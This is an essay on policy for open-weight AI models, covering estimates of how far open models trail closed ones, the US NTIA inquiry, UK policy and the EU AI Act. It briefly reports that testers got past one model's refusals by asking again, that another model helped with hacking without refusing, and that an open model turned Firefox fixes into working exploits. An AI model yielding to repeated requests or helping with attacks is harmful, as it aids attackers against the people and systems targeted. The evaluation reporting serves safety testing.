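Marginal risk changes over time because the models being compared keep changing. The first open model with a dangerous ability may add a lot of risk, because people could previously get that ability only from a company that could monitor their use and cut off their access. A second open model with the same ability adds much less.

Epoch AI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag is the average time between the two dates. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it estimated an average of four months for the year so far.

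These figures depend on what counts as catching up. In the May analysis, an open model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. Requiring its central estimate to be higher than the older leader's would have raised the lag from four months to six.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the models' scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI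 Trends Report*, using outside data, puts the gap at four to eight months and describes it as narrower than two years earlier.

General scores are only a rough guide to a particular danger, so in July 2026 AISI published its own estimate for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, some suited to people with little security knowledge and others to experts with ten years' experience. It also tested them on longer attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

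On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter criterion |
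| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. But the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also treats the results from the longer attacks as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

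The gap may not stay this small. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the open models it tested matched only older closed models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, and it helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

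These results weaken the assumption, made in the 2024 analysis of software vulnerabilities, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders may still keep better access, but their lead on any given capability now lasts only some months, and it protects users only if fixes reach them in time.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had no evidence of attackers doing something like this with an open model. The Firefox study shows that it is possible, but not that attackers have done it or how much harder the same work would be with a hosted model.

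Open models have helped defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

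### The dispute over the test itself

Critics of the marginal-risk test worry that a series of releases can each pass it while together adding a dangerous amount of risk. Suppose each major release makes a certain kind of attack 2% more likely to succeed than it was after the previous release. No trial the size of RAND's or Hong and colleagues' could detect a change that small, so each release would pass. After 30 releases, the chance of success would be 1.02^30 ≈ 1.8 times what it was at the start.

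One remedy would be to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2023, instead of with the newest open model. But this would be unfair to a developer whose model adds almost nothing to what people can already download. The developer would be held responsible for all the earlier releases too, and withholding its model would protect hardly anyone.

Critics also object to requiring proof of harm before restricting open weights, because nobody can undo a release. Much of the best evidence of harm appears only after the weights are public. For example, researchers could trace abuse imagery to Stable Diffusion because the model was already in wide use, and by then it was too late to withdraw it. These critics therefore see an inconclusive study as a reason to delay release.

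Defenders of the test, which NTIA also adopted for its 2024 report, reply that without a comparison, nothing would limit what a government could restrict. Search engines, textbooks and chemistry courses all help some criminals. If the possibility of helping a criminal were enough to justify restricting a model, it would also justify restricting these, along with most of the models already available. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further measures once research had reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant added risk. They also wanted governments to have good justification before imposing heavy duties on open developers.

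They acknowledged that their test doesn't weigh the risk of publishing a model against the benefits or account for the downsides of withholding it, and that it can't assess dangers nobody has thought of. The test alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish a particular model.

The defenders seem right that any restriction needs a comparison, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it would reduce harm. But the critics are right that failing to find added risk means little when studies are small and models keep improving. How much evidence to require should depend on how bad the possible harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. A model that might help someone start a pandemic would therefore justify more caution than one that writes better phishing emails, even if the evidence for both were equally weak.

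## What did the 2023 US executive order and the NTIA inquiry decide about widely available weights?

In 2024 the US government chose to keep the publication of open weights legal while it gathered more evidence on whether to restrict it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of very large models to report to the government and ordered an inquiry into widely available weights. NTIA ran the inquiry and in July 2024 advised against restrictions "at this time". It also proposed a monitoring system to show when that advice should change. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

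### What the order required

The order's main category was the "dual-use foundation model", which the Federal Register text defines as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

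A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and built-in safeguards did not exempt it. This part of the definition fits open-weight models well, better than the size requirement does. NTIA later pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion parameters are too few to meet the definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

The order required companies to report on these models under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models had performed in red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Until official testing guidance appeared, they had to include any red-teaming results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities,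 the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, so officials would have learned from the reports who could train a covered model quickly.

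None of this restricted publication. A company planning an open release could comply by describing its plans and handing over its test results, even if those results were worrying. Once it published the weights, it could no longer say who had them, but the order didn't penalise that. Few open models came near the general threshold, and even Llama 3.1 405B fell well below it.

Section 4.6 of the order, which dealt directly with open weights, cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. Another section required the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to oversee the training, deployment, publication or use of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. Both sections called for advice and imposed no rules on developers.

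### What NTIA asked, and who replied

NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 26 February 2024 and gave people 30 days to reply. It had nine questions, most with several parts. Among other things, NTIA asked:

- how many people or organisations must have a model's weights before they count as "widely available", with 10,000 and 1 million as examples;
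- whether anyone could estimate the time between a closed model and an open one of similar performance;
- whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public;
- whether websites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards;
- whether a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP would remain useful in the long term.

In response to the question about numbers, GitHub, a website for sharing code, said that most things posted online stay obscure and that wide availability depends on whether people discover them. NTIA didn't choose a number. It counted a dual-use foundation model's weights as widely available if the developer had released them openly to the public.

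Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge the marginal risk of open weights. They disagreed about what the government should do while that risk was still uncertain.

Supporters of openness wanted the government to avoid special restrictions. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, asked NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with existing tools such as search engines, and stressed benefits particular to open models, including innovation. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, went further in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024). It thought public policy should focus on working with industry to standardise tools for detecting and evaluating AI. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, discussed whether restrictions on weights might violate the First Amendment.

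Other commenters wanted the government to prepare or adopt restrictions. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked the government only to consider whether narrow export controls, which would not affect most open models, might be justified in future for models with worrying biological capabilities.

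OpenAI (2024) took a position between these groups. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risk and reduce any high risk before release, whether they planned to offer an API or publish the weights. Cheaper models would be exempt because an assessment could take up much of a small developer's budget, though a cost threshold would become outdated, like a compute threshold. The proposal is a voluntary version of a duty to assess. It is much milder than the licensing Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate ten months earlier, and it doesn't mention a licence.

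OpenAI's comment took the differences between open and hosted models seriously. OpenAI wanted developers of open models to test modified versions too, as it did with gpt-oss the following year. It also described working with Microsoft to cut off government-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights. For a model that proved severely dangerous, it suggested warning infrastructure companies or limiting API access before wide release, to give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI sold hosted access and had an interest in this argument. The argument is sound, but it supports a delay more than a permanent restriction, since OpenAI expected frontier capabilities to spread widely eventually.

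### The three options

NTIA's report compared three approaches.

| Option | What it could involve | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Bans, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, compulsory staged release, or official approval before publication | Makes it harder for criminals and rival states to build on the models | Hampers research, may drive developers abroad, and achieves little if other countries keep publishing |
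| Monitor and prepare to respond | Tests, audits, disclosures and more expert staff | Keeps open models available while officials learn how to respond to specific risks | Costs the government money and burdens companies, especially small ones |
| Accept or promote openness | No intervention, or subsidies and procurement rules that favour open models | Puts the least burden on developers | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce new dangers |

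NTIA recommended monitoring and some active support for openness, such as subsidies for open models. It did not recommend restricting weights, mainly because it thought the evidence did not justify it. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than they could get from the internet. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought the most significant near-term increase might come from phishing and similar tricks.

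The NTIA's judgement on weapons was stronger than the RAND and OpenAI trials could support, because those trials were inconclusive. But it was reasonable to conclude that nobody had shown a large added risk.

NTIA also argued that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to gather, because researchers, regulators and civil society would learn less about the technology if developers couldn't publish weights. This is true of some evidence, such as what people do with a model on their own machines, but less true of evidence about dangerous capabilities, which officials can often get by testing closed models. NTIA itself treated the capabilities of closed models as a good guide to what open ones could soon do.

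NTIA acknowledged the main weakness of waiting to restrict open weights. It warned that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability had been released. Most research covers models that developers have already released, while a restriction works best on models they haven't. NTIA's advice therefore depended on the government building a monitoring system that worked, because without one the recommendation would in practice mean accepting their open release.

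### Collect, evaluate, act

Under the monitoring system, officials would repeatedly collect evidence about particular risks, compare it with thresholds they had set, and intervene if the risks were serious enough.

To collect evidence, the government would maintain a list of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on systems outside itself, or social, such as how easily people can buy the materials for a weapon. Officials would support research and encourage audits of the most capable closed models, or require those audits where the law allowed.

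NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. This is the closest the report comes to a duty to assess models, but it doesn't say that the tests should be compulsory or that a bad result should block publication.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Suppose a closed model can find and exploit software flaws in January and an open model can do the same in July. The government would then have six months to decide whether to restrict open models with that capability. After July a restriction may achieve little, since people will already have copies of the open model.

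Caleb Withers of CNAS, a Washington think tank, thought that models with widely available weights might fall further behind the leading closed models. His *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) gave rising costs and secrecy as possible reasons. Later measurements don't show the lag growing, and in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put it at only four to seven months for hacking.

A gap this short would leave little time for ordinary policymaking. The order allowed 270 days, almost nine months, for the NTIA inquiry alone. If officials began a similar inquiry on the day a closed model showed a dangerous capability, an open model would probably match it before they reported their findings. Officials would therefore need to agree on the thresholds and prepare the legal response in advance.

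Evaluation would also require a better way to choose which models to watch. NTIA thought training compute could serve as a first filter, but wanted officials to also consider factors such as a model's training data, tested capabilities and number of users. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters, far below the order's size requirement.

A footnote in NTIA's *Recommendations* adds that cheaper training could justify covering more models, because small ones become riskier, or covering fewer, because a broad rule becomes harder to enforce. According to NTIA, the choice depends on the policy.

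The government could restrict access to a model, ranging from a complete ban on distributing it to a rule that the public may use it only on the provider's servers. NTIA described hosted-only access as "less extreme" than a complete ban, but said that either would substantially burden open developers and should require "significant evidence of risk". The government could also order model-sharing websites to remove restricted weights. NTIA thought that in many cases the most effective measures would apply where people try to use a model's output. These might include controlling dangerous materials, improving email filters or helping the victims of abusive images.

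### Did NTIA name a trigger?

Under NTIA's general standard for restricting weights, the government should consider intervening once risks pass their thresholds and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. In its report, NTIA didn't set those thresholds, explain how to weigh biological risk against scientific benefit, specify how much lead time would be too little, or give a deadline for settling these questions.

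An appendix comes closer, with an example of how an agency might handle the risk that AI helps more people make weapons. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. The two answers determine which cell of a grid applies.

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
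|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
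| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific physical materials, and "fine-tuning" means applying security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain kinds of data. If a person with a specialised master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help, using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

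Restricting models is an option in 11 of the template's 16 cells and the only measure listed in two. Even in those two, the agency could decline to recommend it. NTIA stated that the template only illustrates how a decision might work and doesn't propose specific measures or thresholds. The template also leaves out the model's benefits, which officials must weigh under NTIA's general standard.

It would be hard to apply even if an agency adopted it. The 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason not to put mid-2025 models in the column for average people, but officials would still have to choose among the other columns largely on expert judgement.

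NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and it kept the option of restricting certain future classes of models. It didn't find open weights safe. It mentioned the Export Administration Act and new legislation as possible legal routes to a restriction, but didn't examine whether existing law was enough. It placed the burden of proof, at least for the time being, on anyone who wanted to restrict weights, which is the reverse of a presumption of hosted access.

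### After the order was revoked

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. In another order three days later, he directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or change anything that conflicted with the new policy.

NTIA had already finished the inquiry, so there was nothing left to cancel. But the monitoring system it proposed was only a recommendation to a president who had since left office, and the report didn't require any agency to build it. In 2024 NTIA had written that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, and six months was very little time to hire the experts and set the thresholds. The new administration also had less reason to continue the work, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

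Some of the work continued elsewhere in the Commerce Department. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. The institute, which the department renamed CAISI in 2025, has since compared open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with the best closed American ones. This is close to what NTIA had in mind for tracking how far open models trail closed ones. It is less clear whether any agency took over the rest of the system, especially the list of risks with a threshold and a planned response for each. Officials can learn from a comparison that an open model is about to match a dangerous closed one, but without an agreed threshold they would still have to work out whether to act.

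A later Trump order may give officials slightly more time. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, the order followed the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, and AI companies could begin giving the administration access to powerful models a month before release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. If officials used the month before release to test for dangerous capabilities, their lead time would grow from four to seven months to five to eight, still less than the Biden order allowed for NTIA's inquiry.

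## What did the UK consider, and what came of it?

Between 2023 and 2026 the British government asked the public how to regulate open models, advised companies on how to release them, and promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. By mid-October 2026 it had not introduced a bill containing those rules. Conservative and Labour ministers built an institute that tests models with the developers' cooperation, but neither party's ministers proposed a ban on open weights or a legal presumption of hosted access.

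### The white paper's questions

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a 2023 white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own sectors. Ministers did not intend to legislate at first, though they expected eventually to require regulators to take the principles into account. A medical chatbot would therefore face rules because of its medical use, and no official would decide whether anyone could publish the underlying model.

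The government wrote only that open models can improve access to the technology but "can cause harm without adequate guardrails". It was more worried about who would be responsible when something went wrong. If a hospital buys a tool built on a downloaded model and the tool gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie with the hospital, the toolmaker or the model's developer, who may not know the other two exist. Ministers thought it was too soon to change liability law, and feared that putting too much responsibility on developers of foundation models would hamper innovation.

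The UK government asked the public what difficulties AI models, including open-source ones, would pose for regulators trying to determine legal responsibility, whether measuring training compute could help to govern the models, and whether other approaches would work better. It did not ask whether developers should keep model weights private. The government also held roundtables on the regulatory problems facing the open-source community.

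In its question about compute, the government included the idea of a legal duty to report models above a certain size. It noted that compute would become a worse guide to who has access to powerful models if development became more open. A regulator that tracks training runs can find the company that built a model, but not the people who later download it. The government called specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature". Seven months later, President Biden's executive order imposed a similar reporting duty in the United States.

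### Advice to release reversibly first

On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine safety practices for frontier AI companies. It includes most of what researchers meant by structured access, but only as advice.

Companies should deploy a model in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that they can notice harm while they can still limit it. For example, a company might use the model internally, then offer it through an API, then connect it to tools or the internet. Open-sourcing a model is an example of an irreversible deployment.

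The government suggested that companies check the identities of customers who use models through an API, with stricter checks where the risk is higher. Companies could allow only verified users at established businesses, non-profits and universities to fine-tune models, use looser content filters or access models with high potential for misuse. The government also suggested that companies explain why they have reduced a user's access, allow appeals and be ready to withdraw a model quickly. It said outside evaluators should be able to fine-tune models and test versions without safeguards, but through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, unless their own security is good enough.

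The advice on open-sourcing itself was much less definite. Companies were advised to weigh the risks of publishing a model they cannot recall against the benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, which may sometimes outweigh those risks. The advice set no threshold at which a company should keep the weights private, so a developer could follow it carefully and still publish them.

The government stressed that it was not mandating any combination of these practices. Six companies, including Llama 2's developer Meta, published their own safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

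### What the Bletchley summit agreed on

Open weights came up in several of the summit's discussions on 1 November. The chairs' summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), record that a group discussing unpredictable advances in AI was particularly concerned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model. The group also saw benefits of open models for transparency and research, and wanted an open discussion of how to balance the risks and benefits. Another group had licensing and open-source models on its agenda, but its summary contains no recommendations on either.

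The scientists' group thought AI vendors should continue to bear the burden of proving safety. It did not apply this principle to the release of weights, where it would have come close to a presumption in favour of hosted access. It asked only that discussion of open and closed release not be too heated and take account of model size. The UK published the summaries as the summit's chair and stated that they were not British policy.

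The firmest result was on testing. On 2 November, governments and companies recognised that both had a role in testing frontier models before and after deployment, the UK government announced. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta and the French company Mistral AI, both of which publish weights, among the companies in the session. The arrangement was voluntary, and a developer could take part in the tests and then publish the model anyway.

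### The Lords committee on open models and competition

The most direct British treatment of open weights came from Parliament. On 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, a report based on its inquiry. The committee saw a credible security risk in the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models, but thought that banning them entirely would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It wanted the government's new AI Safety Institute to find ways to track models after release, and to review whether some types of model were safe to publish at all.

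The committee was at least as concerned about market concentration. It warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies raced to dominate the market, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. Computer Weekly summarised the argument that open models offer wider access and more competition. A rule against them could therefore strengthen the companies most able to influence the regulator.

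The committee proposed making fair competition an explicit aim of AI policy, which meant protecting low-risk open models from heavy regulation without favouring open models in general. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said the following week that the government must not take sides between open and closed technology, according to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*.

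This position makes sense for most models, since a regulator can leave low-risk ones alone. It is less helpful for a highly capable open model, where promoting competition conflicts with limiting uncontrolled spread. The committee in effect left that case to the institute's review.

Stowell was not satisfied with the government's reply, which the committee published that May. In a letter described in the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, she called for more action on market competition and copyright, and some of her sharpest criticism was about copyright.

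In February 2024, a few days after the Lords report, the UK government published its response to the white paper consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, but only once people understood the risks better. For highly capable models, it would consider binding measures if voluntary ones and existing law proved inadequate. This went further than the white paper, but came with no bill or date for legislation.

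### A promised bill

The Labour Party made a firmer promise in its manifesto for the July 2024 election: binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, and in the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government said it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. The speech didn't include a specific AI bill.

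Neither text mentioned open weights. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. This would roughly have created a duty to assess models, so the UK might have been able to keep its promise in full and still let developers publish weights after testing.

Kyle also promised to consult "shortly" on the proposals. More than a year later his department had not done so, according to *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a PoliticsHome opinion piece by a parliamentarian who had asked for a date and received only a general statement of the government's attitude. In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to a Politico report cited in Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The government's AI update of 7 September 2026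 listed no frontier AI bill.

The next day a Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, presented his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by an AI system's capacity to seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. It would also restrict "precursors", the resources developers could use to build such a system. Officials could conceivably treat the weights of a very capable model as a precursor, but the bill is much more about what people may build than how they release it.

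The government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

### Ministers' reasons, and other people's

Conservative ministers waited to legislate because they thought rushing would place undue burdens on businesses and make it harder to respond to changes in the technology.

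Asked about an AI bill, Labour ministers have mostly described what they are doing instead. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said when asked about the bill that the government does not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions of Parliament, and that many existing rules already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February he told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). In July a minister in the Lords answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

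Regulation at the point of use, like the rules on particular uses that IBM proposed in 2023, does little about a criminal who has downloaded a model. Labour's original promise was about the developers of a few very powerful models, so the argument about the vast majority of systems doesn't really explain why the government dropped that promise.

Narayan addressed open models more directly on 12 October 2026, by which time he sat in cabinet. In his speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he argued that the open distribution of increasingly capable models makes it impossible for Britain to act as "an isolated island" (Narayan, 2026). He promised to make AI a focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to legislate "wherever necessary". His argument is a fair reason to seek international rules, since a British ban would not stop a foreign developer from publishing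 a model. But it doesn't explain why Britain has no testing requirement for companies that already cooperate with its government.

A less flattering explanation from outside government appears in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), which describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers' own statements show some sign of this. Yvette Cooper, as foreign secretary, planned to argue that voluntary commitments from companies were no longer enough, according to a draft speech seen by DIGIT, while the technology department still relied on them.

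### An institute without a veto

The government turned its taskforce on foundation models into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute's remit covered both open-source systems and those with access controls, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stressed its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons. It has more than a hundred technical experts, but it is not a regulator and can't require a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

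The institute's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with developers. A minister told the Lords that it had run more than 30 tests of frontier models within a couple of months, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*. But some risks appear only once people use a model widely, and evaluation tends to lag behind deployment, as GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes.

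Access can also depend on another country's government. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the institute resumed testing frontier models in October 2026, after the US administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. A British testing law might have helped if a company refused to cooperate, but probably not if a foreign government forbade the company to cooperate.

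The institute needs less cooperation to test a model whose weights are public, but it can also get fewer changes made.

| Task | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test it before release | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Test it after release | As a customer, or more deeply if the developer agrees | Download it and test it without asking anyone |
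| See what it can do without safeguards | Ask the developer for such a version, or try to get around the safeguards | Remove the safeguards itself |
| Get a fault corrected | Persuade the developer to correct it for every user | Persuade the developer to publish a new version, while old copies stay in use |
| Stop a dangerous model | Persuade the developer to withdraw it | Warn people, since nobody can recall the copies |

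This let the institute publish its own estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. Its usual way of reducing risk, as Narayan described it in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, is to test systems with their developers to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used". This works less well on open models, because it has to happen before publication, when the institute depends entirely on the developer's consent. If a foreign company publishes a model without involving the institute, the institute can begin testing only when everyone else does.

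The measures that accompanied Narayan's October speech did not change this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that they included no new power, timetable or obligation on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The government did promise to examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. It also said it would extend two pilots that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems (WAM, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). Fixing vulnerabilities protects those systems whether an attacker uses a hosted model or a downloaded one, and it doesn't require any developer's permission.

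## How does the EU AI Act treat open weights?

Unlike Britain, the European Union passed binding rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The AI Act does not forbid publishing weights at any level of capability. It exempts developers of less advanced open models from some documentation requirements, but a developer whose model poses a "systemic risk" has the same duties whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. Some of those duties are much harder to meet after publication. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

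### From Parliament's text to the December compromise

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the other EU institutions were still working on the text, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models. Parliament's Article 28b would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, write technical documentation, and register each model in an EU database. Parliament exempted most other open-source AI components from the law but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption. It set no compute threshold, so a university could have faced the same duties for a small language model as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

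In July 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future replied with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked Parliament to regulate foundation models in proportion to the risk, with separate treatment for different ways of developing and using a model. They also wanted the law to make clear that working together on open components and posting them in a public repository doesn't by itself make someone a regulated provider. Finally, they asked for a research exemption that allowed some testing in real conditions.

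France, Germany and Italy posed a stronger challenge that November, when they opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model's capabilities and limits, and face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, much as IBM had told the US Senate in May. They also had companies to protect, notably Mistral AI in France, which was publishing its weights, and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

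Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. All developers of what the law now called general-purpose AI models would have some transparency duties, and only those with the most advanced models would have to assess and reduce risks. The compromise exempted open-source models from some of the transparency duties, but not from the duties to assess and reduce risks. France, Germany and Italy did not get the self-regulation they wanted, but developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which is a weaker, legally backed form of self-regulation.

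### What an open-source developer escapes

The Act has two exemptions for open source. One covers AI systems, meaning finished tools such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the law doesn't apply to open-source systems unless they are high-risk or prohibited, or interact directly with people. The other, narrower exemption covers the models inside those systems.

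| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
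| Appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere, Article 54 | Exempt | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model, Article 55 | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify as open source, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a clause, set at 700 million monthly users, so on this reading Meta's best-known open-weight models are not open source. The developer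 also can't charge for the model, though it can sell optional support.

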